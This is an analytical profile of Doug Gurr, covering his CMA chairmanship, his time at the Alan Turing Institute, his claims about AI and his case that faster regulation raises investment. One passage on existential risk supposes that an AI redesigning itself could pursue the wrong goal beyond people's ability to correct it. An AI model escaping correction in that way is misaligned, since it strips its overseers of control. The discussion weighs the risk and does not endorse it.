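# Doug Gurr on AI, innovation and economic growth

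## Who is Doug Gurr, and what powers come with his posts?

Doug Gurr is a British business executive and museum director who chairs the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK body that reviews mergers, investigates markets and enforces competition and consumer law. Ministers installed him as interim chair in January 2025 and gave him a full five-year term in February 2026. From 2022 until spring 2026 he also chaired the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, a charity that depends largely on government money. He ran Amazon's UK business before taking these posts.

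Gurr's main public argument is that Britain grows slowly in large part because companies invest too little there, and that they would invest more if regulators were quicker and more predictable. In this argument, he treats AI mostly as one of the industries he would like the investment to reach.

### From mathematics to Amazon

Gurr took two degrees in mathematics at Cambridge and a PhD in computing at Edinburgh, according to the National Museum Directors' Council, and he taught mathematics and computing at the University of Aarhus in Denmark. His 1990 thesis was titled *Semantic frameworks for complexity*, according to the Wikipedia article *Doug Gurr*. That sounds like theoretical computer science rather than the machine learning behind today's AI.

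After a spell in the civil service, Gurr spent six years at the consultancy McKinsey and left as a partner. He then founded an internet start-up, Blueheath, which reached a turnover of £150 million in five years, according to Speakers for Schools' *Dr. Doug Gurr*. After its sale he sat for five years on the board of Asda, the supermarket chain that Walmart then owned.

Gurr worked at Amazon from December 2011 to November 2020, according to the CMA's official biography, *Doug Gurr*. He told MPs in February 2026 that he spent a couple of years as "a sort of de facto No. 2" in the UK, worked in China from 2014 to 2016, and then took the top UK job (Business and Trade Committee, *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026). Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing arm, expanded in the UK while he was head there, as the journalist Yan (2026) pointed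 out in *Inside ex-Amazon Exec’s Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog*.

When the CMA investigated Amazon's purchase of a 16% stake in the food delivery company Deliveroo, Gurr led for Amazon. In his speech *Competition for growth* (2025), he recalled that the inquiry took more than 18 months and did not feel very proportionate or very predictable. The CMA's current reform programme is called the 4Ps, and three of the Ps are pace, predictability and proportionality. Gurr strongly backs the programme, though he credits it to the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell.

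Since December 2020 he has directed the Natural History Museum in London, and the government has confirmed that he can keep that job while he chairs the CMA. He told the Business and Trade Committee that over the previous year he had worked 40 hours a week for the museum and about 15 for the CMA.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* dates Gurr's appointment as the institute's chair to 1 July 2022. His predecessor, Howard Covington, who had been chair since 2015, welcomed him in a foreword published with the institute's accounts (Alan Turing Institute, 2022). The chair leads the board of trustees, who are legally responsible for how the charity is run, but Gurr did not direct the institute's research.

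Gurr no longer chairs the Alan Turing Institute. The Guardian's *UK's Leading AI Research Institute Told to Make 'Significant' Changes* (3 April 2026) reported that he had resigned that week, following his permanent appointment at the CMA. Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'* gave the same reason. By July the institute was advertising for a new chair to work roughly 30 days a year, with applications due on the 27th. For about 14 months, then, Gurr chaired both the national AI institute and the CMA, the regulator with powers over the largest technology firms.

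### How he came to the CMA

Marcus Bokkerink had chaired the CMA since September 2022. In the press release *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), dated 21 January, the government said that the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had accepted Bokkerink's resignation, but gave little explanation for it. The government credited Bokkerink with delivering all five of the priorities he had set himself, and did not identify any decision it thought the CMA had got wrong.

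Ministers did set out the direction they wanted. Reynolds and the Chancellor had just met the heads of the main regulators and asked them to "tear down the barriers hindering business". Reynolds said he wanted regulators, including the CMA, "supercharging the economy with pro-business decisions". Gurr's own statement that day was a little more careful. He said he looked forward to helping deliver investment and growth "in a framework of effective competition and consumer protection".

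Few people outside government thought Bokkerink's resignation was voluntary. The Financial Times headlined its story "Ministers force out Chair of UK's competition regulator". Macfarlanes, a law firm, reported in *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope* that government concerns were widely believed to have forced him out. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told Gurr that his predecessor "was effectively removed". Retail Systems' *Former Amazon executive named permanent chair of UK competition watchdog* attributed the departure to disputes over the CMA's strategic direction. Yan wrote that ministers ousted Bokkerink over what critics described as heavy-handed regulation of business, especially of technology companies. Most likely, ministers objected to the CMA's priorities and its reputation among investors, and wanted a chair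 whose appointment would itself send a message.

As he was leaving, Bokkerink warned against the CMA becoming "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests". A year later, another MP on the committee, Joshua Reynolds, quoted the warning to Gurr and asked what it meant. Gurr said he could not speak for Bokkerink.

The business minister Madders (2025) told Parliament in *Competition and Markets Authority* that the interim appointment was for up to 18 months and that an open competition would follow. Twenty-seven people applied. The assessment panel interviewed five at most and judged only Gurr appointable, according to Yan. Peter Kyle, by then Business Secretary, announced Gurr as his choice on 23 February 2026 in *Doug Gurr selected as preferred candidate for Chair of CMA*. The Business and Trade Committee questioned Gurr the next day and accepted him with reservations in its report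 of 26 February, *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate* (2026). Ministers confirmed him on 27 February in *Doug Gurr confirmed as the new Chair of the CMA* (2026). The committee could not have stopped the appointment, since ministers have to consider a committee's view of a candidate but need not follow it.

### What the chair can and cannot decide

The CMA has about 1,100 staff and covers the whole economy. It can block a merger or clear it with conditions. It can examine a market where customers seem to be getting a poor deal, as it has done with vets, infant formula and road fuel. It can also take action against firms that mislead consumers or restrict competition. Cardell, as chief executive, manages the work. The CMA's *Doug Gurr* lists the chair's formal duties as leading the board, setting the overall strategic direction with it, and representing the CMA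 to ministers, Parliament and the public.

Gurr's powers do not include deciding merger cases. The CMA reviews mergers in two phases, a structure Gurr traces to the joining of two older bodies. Cases that raise serious concerns go to a second, in-depth phase, where members of the independent panel decide the outcome. The panel is a pool of outside experts who work separately from the board, and it also decides in-depth market investigations. "I am legally not permitted to have any involvement in those decisions," Gurr told the Business and Trade Committee.

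Gurr criticised this arrangement because MPs can question the board and ministers can set its priorities, but neither can do the same with the people who decide the cases. He called this a broken link of accountability. He also said that the two-phase process is slow and baffles foreign companies. In January 2026 the Department for Business and Trade opened a consultation on replacing the panel system with a model closer to the one the CMA uses for digital markets. The CMA's board supported the idea. Gurr insisted that independent experts would still make each decision, but the change would involve the board, and therefore its chair, more closely in merger cases than the law allowed when he spoke.

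For each digital markets case, the CMA forms a committee, and the law requires most of its members to be non-executives, who are not CMA staff. Gurr said that he had never sat on one, but that nothing prevented him from doing so. In March 2026 he announced his recusal (stepping aside because of a real or apparent conflict of interest) from the CMA's decision on cloud computing, which involves Amazon.

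The chair has no vote on individual cases but can still influence the CMA's work through the board. The board decides which digital investigation the CMA opens next and gives the case committees guidance that they must take into account. It also approves the strategy and the annual plan, which determine where staff and money go.

### The strategic steer

The board, in turn, takes direction from the government through the strategic steer, a published statement of the priorities that ministers want the CMA to weigh. Gurr told MPs that an elected government should decide how much weight to give growth as against consumer protection, while independent experts, whom he prefers to courts or politicians for this purpose, should decide whether a particular merger goes ahead. Ministers can therefore use the steer to tell the CMA to give investment more weight, but not to approve a particular deal.

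Ministers promised a new, growth-focused steer on the day they appointed him, and Gurr said that the CMA's later strategy and plan clearly reflect it. He also suggested that the CMA had lacked a clear steer in the past and had to invent its own, although the government's word "new" implies that there had been an earlier one. He said that in 12 months he had seen "absolutely no interference of any kind" in individual decisions.

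That may well be true, and the line between priorities and cases is sensible. But it is less secure than Gurr made it sound, because the ministers who write the steer also choose the chair. Bokkerink's exit gave every later chair a reason to read the steer broadly.

### How the digital markets regime works

The CMA's newest powers, which are also the ones that matter most for large AI developers, come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and have been in force since January 2025. They apply to a firm only after the CMA has investigated it and given it strategic market status (SMS).

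To be designated, a firm must have a turnover of £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA must also find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a particular digital activity. The status applies only to that activity. Google has it for general search and search advertising, and separately for mobile platforms, meaning its operating system, browser and app store. Apple has it for mobile platforms. The CMA made all three designations in October 2025, and neither company appealed.

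The sums at stake explain the choice of targets. In *Competition for growth*, Gurr said that Google handles more than 90% of UK searches and that British firms spend more than £10 billion a year on its search advertising. He said the app economy accounts for 1.5% of GDP and around 400,000 jobs.

Designation lasts five years. It imposes no rules by itself and, as Gurr stressed, "doesn't presume wrongdoing", but it lets the CMA act on the problems it has found. The CMA can impose a conduct requirement, which is a legally binding rule on how the firm behaves, or make a pro-competition intervention, which aims to bring more rivals into the market. It can also accept a voluntary commitment from the firm to change.

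The CMA began with voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on their mobile platforms, including one to rank apps fairly in their app stores. Gurr defended this approach as faster, and told MPs that the CMA would monitor the results and go "straight in there with conduct requirements" if the commitments failed. But Byrne called them "frankly legally meaningless". A firm that breaks a voluntary commitment has broken no binding rule, so the CMA would have to impose one before it could enforce it.

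### What he has said in public, and when

Gurr has held two posts with a direct bearing on AI, yet AI has seldom been his subject. By his own account he has also talked on podcasts and at conferences. His main dated statements since he took the Turing chair are these:

- **26 July 2023.** As Turing chair he welcomed a new chief executive, Jean Innes, at what he called a "pivotal time" for the development and regulation of AI. The remark appears in the University of Edinburgh's *The Alan Turing Institute appoints Jean Innes as new CEO* (2023).
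- **September 2024.** In a foreword for the Alan Turing Institute (2024) he ranked AI among the most important technologies of the time, in a sentence thanking the outgoing and incoming chief executives.
- **21 January 2025.** His statement on becoming interim chair of the CMA concerned investment and growth, with no mention of AI.
- **17 June 2025.** He gave a talk about his museum, advertised in Pi Capital's *The Natural History Museum* (2025).
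- **15 August 2025.** With Innes he answered ministers who wanted the Turing to do more defence work, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).
- **September 2025.** He commented on Innes's resignation and the institute's next phase, in a statement carried by The Independent.
- **23 October 2025.** The CMA published *Competition for growth*, his first keynote as its chair. AI comes up twice, once as a promising British industry and once as a tool for detecting rigged bids for public contracts.
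- **23 February 2026.** His statement as preferred candidate for the permanent post was about growth and household prosperity.
- **24 February 2026.** He gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, mostly on investment, enforcement and Amazon. He praised the CMA's own AI team and its tools for handling evidence.
- **4 March 2026.** He wrote to the committee about his recusal from the cloud decision. Parliament published the letter a week later as the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026).

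## What does Gurr say AI is good for, and which dangers does he take seriously?

Gurr's fullest statement on AI is *AI at the coalface*, a short article from 2025, when he chaired the Alan Turing Institute and was interim chair of the CMA. He writes that he often asks business leaders how AI creates value, and the article is his own answer. He takes a manager's view of the technology, and says nothing about chatbots and very little about what AI might become.

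### Faster decisions, rather than better ones

Gurr compares any organisation, from a company to a university, to a machine that constantly makes decisions. People, chance or a computer can make those decisions. He calls AI "just a sophisticated decision-making tool", which turns information into numbers, runs an algorithm on them and produces an output.

Gurr says decisions can improve in quality ("fidelity") or speed ("velocity"). He says the real issue is often speed, and that AI can be "billions of times faster". He thinks most debates about automation assume that AI is valuable because it makes better decisions than people do. As an example of better quality, he mentions systems that spot possible skin cancer in photographs better than some specialists.

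This is a useful correction, because a specialist's skill makes no difference if nobody has time to look at the scan. The picture suits software that sorts, scores or forecasts, but it suits AI agents less well because they choose and carry out long chains of steps towards a goal. The main concern with agents is whether anyone can follow what they are doing and stop them.

Gurr's first example is retinal scans, which can show signs of diabetes and other serious illnesses. Experts have time to read only a small fraction of them. He argues that even a "minimally effective" algorithm would create immense value if it checked every scan and picked out the few that need a closer look.

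He gives no figures, but we can test the argument with invented ones. If 1,000 people in 100,000 have a disease, and the algorithm catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it finds 900 patients, most of whom would otherwise have gone unexamined. It also sends 9,900 healthy people to the same overstretched experts, who must see 12 people for each one who is ill. Cutting the false alarms from 10% to 2% would shorten that queue by almost three quarters. So quality still matters a great deal, because it determines how useful the speed is.

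Gurr gives better figures for the fossil case. The rock around a dinosaur fossil often contains microscopic remains such as pollen and plankton, and because these changed over time, they show how old the rock is. To date one sample, a postdoctoral researcher at the Natural History Museum, whom Gurr calls Tom, had to spend ten days at a microscope making about 2,000 observations. Tom and a machine learning specialist then spent four to five weeks on a model that analyses images of the samples. Gurr says that the model is 98.5% accurate and 30,000 times faster than Tom, and that the museum was preparing to sell it as a service.

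Ten eight-hour days come to 288,000 seconds, so Tom spent a little over two minutes on each observation. The model would need about ten seconds for the whole sample. Even if two people worked on the model full time for five weeks, it would save that much labour after about five samples. The saving on the whole job is smaller because someone still has to collect, prepare and photograph the rock. If that takes a day, the job shrinks from 11 days to about one.

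If the 98.5% refers to single observations, the model gets about 30 of the 2,000 wrong. Scattered mistakes hardly matter when the date rests on the overall mix of species, but when it rests on a few specimens of a rare, short-lived species, 30 wrong identifications could outnumber the real finds. A mistake the model makes every time is worse, since a bigger sample will not cancel it out. Gurr does not say how often Tom is wrong, which a customer would want to know.

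### Is AI weather forecasting a million times cheaper?

Gurr's boldest figure is about weather forecasting. He writes that in tests, models from the Turing's work with the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, matched the accuracy of existing supercomputers while being "a million times cheaper and faster". The published results largely support his claim about accuracy, but not the million-fold gain in cost and speed.

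The two bodies' joint model is called FastNet. Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025) trained it on weather records from 1980 to 2021 and tested it on 2022, as they report in *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*. At up to seven days ahead, it made smaller errors than the Met Office's existing global model on every variable they compared except a measure of pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere, where the older model did better for the first four days. The comparison used a grid with points more than 150 km apart at the equator, so it is weak evidence about local forecasts, which Gurr singled out as the weakness of traditional models. On speed and computing power, Daub and colleagues write only that models of this kind need "a small fraction of the time and compute".

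A figure near a million can be calculated for another model, Aardvark Weather, which Cambridge researchers developed with the Turing's support. Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) report in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* that Aardvark produces a full forecast in about one second on four graphics chips. The leading European system needs around 1,000 node-hours, each of which is an hour of work by one unit of a supercomputer. That is about 900,000 times as many machine-seconds. But this ratio doesn't measure cost or waiting time, because a supercomputer unit and a graphics chip are very different machines, and a supercomputer runs many units at once.

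Vaughan and colleagues put the saving in computing at roughly a thousandfold. The University of Cambridge's *Fully AI driven weather prediction system could start revolution in forecasting* describes Aardvark as tens of times faster, with thousands of times less computing power. In October 2025, the Turing gave the same figures for its recent forecasting work, as Horton (2025) reported in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*.

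A millionfold gain in speed is implausible anyway. If a forecast that takes one second to produce were a million times faster than the older method, that method would take eleven and a half days, so a ten-day forecast would be out of date before it was finished.

Forecasters also still need their supercomputers. Daub and colleagues trained FastNet on records that a conventional physics-based model helped produce, and its daily trial forecasts start from the Met Office's conventional estimate of current conditions. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes those daily runs as a non-operational trial. Gurr also called the method "physics-constrained", whereas Daub and colleagues call their first version "purely data-driven". The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes work on guiding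 the model towards physically consistent forecasts.

There is better evidence for his wider point that cheap forecasts could reach people who have never had good ones. In Vaughan and colleagues' tests, Aardvark's local temperature forecasts for West Africa and the Pacific beat a corrected version of the European forecasts at every lead time.

### The dangers he names

The danger Gurr writes about most is managing machines badly. Machines already handle billions of tasks such as credit checks, stock control and pricing. Firms have over a century of experience in managing people, he says, but are still learning how to manage machines, a problem he knew from Amazon. A machine with poor data or an outdated algorithm can fail very fast, sometimes catastrophically, and many of the people who install such systems lack the training to run them. His argument about speed applies to mistakes too, since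 a program can repeat a pricing error thousands of times in a minute, while a clerk would make only a few before someone noticed.

He also worries about trust, and says that human oversight is sometimes necessary even where the machine performs better. He does not explain how to add that oversight without losing speed. If Tom had to check all 2,000 of the model's identifications, much of the time saved would be lost. People would have to check only a sample, or only those with low confidence scores, and accept some errors.

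Gurr is also concerned about who profits from the UK's data. He writes that the UK has some of the world's most valuable datasets and often gives them to businesses for free, although much of the resulting value does not benefit the UK. He asks whether taxpayers should subsidise this. The question is fair, but he proposes no price or licence, and a fee that a giant company would barely notice could shut out a British start-up.

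Criminals keep Gurr "up at night". He says that while running Amazon's business in China he saw how organised crime can exploit advanced technology, and he thinks concern about hostile states often overshadows this risk. He gives no example, but the worry follows from his own case for AI, because if AI makes expert work cheap for a museum, it can also do so for a fraudster.

Gurr calls regulation of AI "essential" and expects the country that balances it well with innovation to attract investment.

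### Why he thinks the existential threat is "overstated"

Gurr only briefly addresses whether AI could threaten humanity's survival. He believes the idea is "overstated" and diverts attention from more immediate concerns, which he turns to next.

That is an argument about priorities. Ministers and regulators have limited time, and a distant danger can distract them from a present one. But the argument has no bearing on how likely the distant danger is, and Gurr offers no reason to think the risk is small.

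George Williamson, who became the Turing's chief executive in 2026, comes closer to giving a reason. Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that Williamson has seen no convincing evidence for the percentages some people in the industry quote for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. This is a good objection to the precision of the numbers but a weaker one to the concern itself, because there are no past cases from which to calculate the odds.

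The British government has since expressed more concern. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

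Gurr accepts part of the case for taking this seriously. He says that failures can be rapid and sometimes catastrophic, and that people are still learning how to manage machines. If such a system could also redesign itself or its successors, people might have little time to notice that it was pursuing the wrong goal, and could lose the ability to correct it. Gurr could reply that this last step is speculative, but he would have to argue the point, and he does not do so in the article. The two sets of concerns also compete less than he implies, since incident reports and independent checks would help with a faulty credit-scoring system too.

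### From public good to national defence

At the Alan Turing Institute, Gurr's priorities came to differ from what its main funder wanted. In 2023 he introduced the institute's new strategy, *Turing 2.0*, with a foreword headed "Technology for public good". He wanted AI to be "ethical, transparent, and equitable", and named health, defence and security, and the environment as the main challenges. His list of the institute's achievements began with its guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector.

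The institute was already in difficulty. In April 2024 an independent panel found clear value in its work but judged its governance "not fit for purpose", according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). Gurr had arrived seven years after the institute's founding and inherited at least part of the problem. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, still agreed to give it £100 million over five years.

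In the summer of 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Gurr that defence and national security should "form a core" of the institute's activities. He added that its leadership should reflect the new focus, The Independent reported. Staff said Kyle had threatened to withdraw its funding. Kyle later chose Gurr as permanent chair of the CMA.

Gurr and his chief executive, Jean Innes, replied on 15 August that the Turing would "step up" its defence work, and called it "our duty" to help protect the country, according to Times Higher Education. But Gurr wrote that defence should not be the "sole focus" and that some health and environmental work would continue, the BBC reported in *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

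Horton reported that by October the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. Because that total includes completed work, it is not a count of cuts. BusinessCloud reported that the institute had closed or transferred around a quarter of its more than 100 projects, many of them on health inequalities, online safety and digital ethics. These topics are similar to the "immediate societal concerns" that Gurr thinks deserve more attention than extinction.

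To explain the choice, staff alleged that Gurr and other leaders had said at a meeting in September that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported the claim. In the same article, the Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones, who had wanted the institute to advise the government on ethical regulation, called a near-exclusive focus on defence "a perversion" of its original mission. Harin Sellahewa, a computing professor at the University of Buckingham, warned in Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) that the narrower focus could exclude many researchers.

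Gurr defended the change in an interview for the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*, saying that the world had probably become much more dangerous, that data and technology would play a growing part in conflict, and that the Turing had long worked in these areas. He also had little room to refuse, because the institute got most of its income from the government. Gurr's critics thought he had made the institute too narrow, but UKRI later wanted it narrower still. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, published in April 2026, recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core.

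### The whistleblowers' claims

In August 2025, during the dispute over defence, staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, that the Turing's leaders had misused public money, presided over a toxic culture and failed to deliver on the institute's mission. According to the BBC, they said that spending decisions had been made without "evidence of trustee oversight", and that they had raised their concerns with the leadership, including Gurr, but "no meaningful action" had followed. The complaint was directly about the board Gurr chaired, because oversight is the trustees' job.

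In the October interview Gurr told the BBC that a third party had "independently investigated" all the concerns and that they had "no substance". He sympathised with staff but did not apologise. The whistleblowers, who still worked at the institute and spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs, said its reputation was "in tatters". By then the chief technology officer and three senior directors had left or were leaving, Innes had resigned, and the Charity Commission was still looking into the complaint.

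Gurr did not name the investigator, so outsiders could not judge how independent the inquiry had been. The handling of an earlier complaint to UKRI gives some reason for caution. The Turing said this complaint was independently investigated and raised no concerns. But UKRI said it had passed the complaint to the charity's own whistleblowing team and had not investigated it directly, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). The team may well have hired an outsider. Even so, Gurr was asking the public to accept a finding without saying who had made it or publishing the evidence, while the regulator's case was still open.

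The April 2026 review partly supported the complaint that the institute was failing in its mission, but did not settle the claims about culture or misuse of money. The reviewers found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They also recommended "reinstating" external scientific advice, which implies that the institute had let it lapse. Gurr left as the review came out. By 30 November, with Williamson in charge, a further review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

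## How does he think regulation can raise growth?

Gurr thinks regulators can raise growth by giving companies the confidence to invest. He has argued this since his first weeks at the CMA. In January 2025 he complained in the Financial Times about "lengthy and uncertain investigations", according to City AM's *CMA chair pledges to speed up decision-making after government backlash*. He made the same case that week in the CMA blog post *Competition that drives growth and investment* (2025). Later in 2025, in his City AM article *CMA chair*, he called growth "the only way out" of high debt, record taxes and strained public services.

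He set out the argument most fully in his October 2025 speech and his evidence to MPs in February 2026. Growth depends on business investment, because new buildings, equipment and software let each worker produce more. The UK has had too little investment for years. Big companies can choose which country to invest in, and their projects may take 10, 20 or 30 years to pay back, so they want to know roughly what the rules will be. If the rules are unclear or decisions are slow, they wait or go elsewhere. A quicker and more predictable regulator should therefore bring in more investment.

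Gurr accepts that skills and access to markets matter too. But when the MP Yuan Yang asked whether the CMA had contributed to 15 years of low investment, he said he was "not the best person to comment" on the past. A better CMA can do less to solve that problem if the CMA did little to cause it.

Gurr mentioned AI briefly in the speech, naming it and life sciences as sectors where the UK has a comparative advantage and needs capital. He ended by calling the regulatory regime a "strategic national asset", meaning that the UK could attract companies by being a better place to deal with regulators. He did not say which AI investments the CMA had deterred, or how many it might attract.

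### Is the UK bottom of the G7?

Gurr overstated the case when he told MPs he thought UK business investment had been the lowest in the G7 in each of the last 15 years. In 2023, UK companies invested 11.1% of GDP, a higher share than in Canada but lower than in Germany (12%), France (12.7%) and Japan (18.2%), according to the think tank IPPR's *Revealed* (2026). An earlier IPPR analysis, also titled *Revealed*, put the UK last in 2022 for the third year running, which implies that it was not last in 2019.

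The UK does come last on total investment, which includes government spending and housing. This investment stood at 18.9% of GDP in early 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Business investment in the UK* (2026). Germany was the next lowest, at 20%, in figures that The Independent published for late 2025.

His broader point still holds. Oxford Economics' *The UK's Investment Shortfall* (2026) found that the UK had invested less than almost every comparable economy for at least 25 years, and that the gap was concentrated in business investment. Glocker, writing for the OECD, links weak investment to the UK's poor productivity since the financial crisis.

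But the possible gain is smaller than Gurr's language suggests. Oxford Economics estimated that raising UK business investment to the G7 average by 2040 would make GDP 1.7% higher than otherwise. That gain is worthwhile, at about £1,540 a household, but it adds only around 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. The estimate also assumes that the UK closes the whole investment gap, and a competition regulator could close only part of it.

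### Would clearer rules bring in more money?

Uncertainty about regulation might delay investment because a company can gain by waiting to see the rules, even when building now looks profitable. Suppose a factory costs £100 million and the government will settle new rules next year. Under good rules the factory will be worth £150 million, and under bad ones £70 million, with equal odds. Building now gives an average profit of £10 million. If the company waits and builds only under good rules, it makes £50 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £25 million before allowing for the delay.

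If the government settled the rules today, the company would build a year sooner if the rules were good, but it still would not build if they were bad. This fits Gurr's account of "pent-up demand" after a period of "wait and see", and it suggests that much of the gain would be one-off. The lasting gain would come from international companies that would otherwise have built in another country.

A study by Oxford Economics gives his case some support. It draws on work by the IMF, the OECD, the Bank of England and others, and lists unpredictable policy as one of three things that set the UK apart. The other two are taxes on business property and the cost of building and running new capacity. Airport and rail companies, which would gain from friendlier policy, helped pay for the study. "Policy" also covers much more than the CMA, including tax and planning. A firm choosing a site for an AI data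 centre might care more about electricity prices, which IPPR says are among the highest in Europe for British industry.

### Investment within limits

Byrne, the committee's chair, asked Gurr what he would do about an investment that reduced competition. Gurr replied that this was a "constrained optimisation problem". The aim is the most business investment possible, subject to two "absolute constraints": no loss of competition and no harm to consumers. As a formula:

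**Maximise I, subject to C ≥ C₀ and P ≥ P₀**

Here I is business investment, C is the strength of competition and P is how well consumers are protected. C₀ and P₀ are the lowest levels of C and P the regulator will accept, which seem to be today's levels.

Byrne took this to mean that investment came second. Gurr resisted the word "second", but Byrne was right in practice, because a project may not breach either limit, however much investment it would bring. Three invented projects show how this works.

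| Project | Investment | Effect on competition | Effect on customers | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer builds a factory | £200 million | Four suppliers become five | They save £10 million a year | Yes |
| A supplier buys a large rival and modernises its plants | £500 million | Four suppliers become three | They pay £40 million a year more | No |
| A company builds a research centre, on condition that it can buy a tiny rival | £2 billion | Slightly weaker | They pay £1 million a year more | No |

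Most people weighing £2 billion of research against £1 million a year would probably accept the third project, but Gurr's rule forbids it. The best answer is to change the deal so that the company builds the centre and someone else buys the rival. Under its current plan, the CMA should clear every deal that effective remedies can fix, according to Wolters Kluwer's *CMA Charts a New Course for 2026/27*. The CMA's *Vandemoortele required to sell UK plant following pastry merger investigation* describes a recent case in which the regulator made a frozen pastry company sell a factory. But if the company in the example refuses to change its terms, the country loses the whole £2 billion under Gurr's rule.

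In practice the CMA is less strict than Gurr's rule. The legal test for a merger is whether it causes a *substantial* lessening of competition, so the CMA can clear a merger that reduces competition slightly. Macfarlanes' *The year in UK mergers* describes how the CMA cleared a merger of two credit card processors, FIS and TSYS, with a combined market share of 70–80%. The deal added less than five percentage points to that share, and the two companies had seldom competed for the same contracts.

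Gurr may simply mean "no serious loss", but then someone has to decide what counts as serious, which brings back the trade-off he wanted to avoid. He also wants ministers to use the strategic steer to set weights, which is hard to reconcile with absolute limits. With weights, enough investment can make up for some harm, and Gurr has not said which method should take priority when the two give different results.

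Measuring the limits is difficult as well. The CMA can count competitors, look at market shares and estimate prices. In its impact assessment for 2025–26, it estimates that its work benefits consumers by about £3.3 billion a year, including £750 million from merger control. But it is much harder to estimate the value of a product that a rival would have invented if it had survived. Merger decisions are also forecasts, so if "absolute" meant no risk of harm at all, the CMA could approve very few mergers.

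Byrne raised the case of a company that buys hundreds of small firms to stop them becoming rivals. Each purchase might look harmless even if the total effect is serious. The CMA has been better able to deal with this since January 2025, as Macfarlanes explains. It can review a deal if one company has more than a third of a market and UK turnover above £350 million, even when the other company is small. But it still needs a way to judge the purchases together.

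Yang asked whether the rule treated today's levels of competition and consumer protection as the right ones. Gurr said no: "I think we need to do more." He gave the example of fake online reviews, where no company wanted to act alone and the regulator had to step in. This was a good answer, but it changes the rule. C₀ and P₀ then have to be set above today's levels, and he did not say by how much.

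### The case for speed

Gurr's example of a slow regulator is the 18-month Deliveroo review. If the buyer of a £100 million stake needs a return of 8% a year, a delay that long costs it about £12 million, before legal fees. Amazon could wait, and the CMA eventually cleared the deal. A start-up waiting for the money might not survive that long. Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, makes this point in its *Harnessing competition to drive investment*.

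The 4Ps programme, whose fourth P is process, is meant to prevent this. Gurr said in October 2025 that the CMA had already made more than 75 changes under it. In *Mergers charter one year on* (2026), the CMA says it aims to finish the talks that come before a formal merger review within 40 working days, and then to clear simple cases within 25.

The early results are good. According to figures on the Law Society's website, the CMA met both targets in every case they covered in 2025–26, although companies opted out of the first target twice and the CMA set it aside once. The early talks took 39 working days on average, down from 71 the year before, and simple reviews took 24, down from 36. At those averages, a simple deal would take about 13 weeks in all, compared with 21 the year before. But the talks took only 28 days in 2017–18, so the CMA has mostly reversed its own slowdown.

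Saving eight weeks on a £100 million deal is worth about £1.2 million at the same 8%. Companies will welcome that, but it would rarely decide where they invest for the next 20 years. Most new factories and laboratories need no merger approval. Buying an existing company also doesn't count as business investment in the official statistics, because they measure spending on assets such as buildings, machinery and software. Faster merger reviews can raise measured investment only indirectly, for example when a start-up spends the money a buyer puts in on such assets.

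Speed can also make decisions less predictable. The CMA now publishes decisions of six or seven pages in simple cases, which Macfarlanes says saves considerable time but may not be ideal for transparency. The consultancy Compass Lexecon argues in *UK Mergers* (2026) that companies need the reasoning to prepare their own cases. A company planning a later merger can learn little from a short approval that does not explain what would have led to a refusal.

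### Public contracts and open data

Two of Gurr's ideas would raise investment by increasing competition, so they fit his rule easily. One is to make it easier for young companies to sell to the public sector. Executives have told him they sell in many countries but not in the UK, because its procurement rules are so complex. A first contract with an NHS trust or the Ministry of Defence would help a young company win other customers, and more bidders should mean better prices for taxpayers.

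Gurr told MPs that central government alone spent £385 billion on procurement in a year, but the Cabinet Office gives that figure for all public procurement. The Institute for Government (2025) puts the total above £400 billion and agrees that several barriers stop the government from using it well.

The CMA can only advise on public procurement. When Gurr complained about its complexity in his speech, a new law meant to simplify it had already been in force for eight months. In September 2026 the CMA's *Public procurement in the national interest* said the country was still not using its buying power as well as it could. One reason was that officials have to pursue so many aims at once, from value for money to national security and local jobs. Using procurement to help start-ups grow adds another aim.

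Gurr also wants new firms to have access to data that established companies hold. His model is open banking, in which the CMA made the largest banks let customers share their account data with other companies. Start-ups could then build budgeting and payment services without first winning millions of bank customers. He sees a similar opportunity in Fuel Finder, a scheme to publish the price at every petrol pump.

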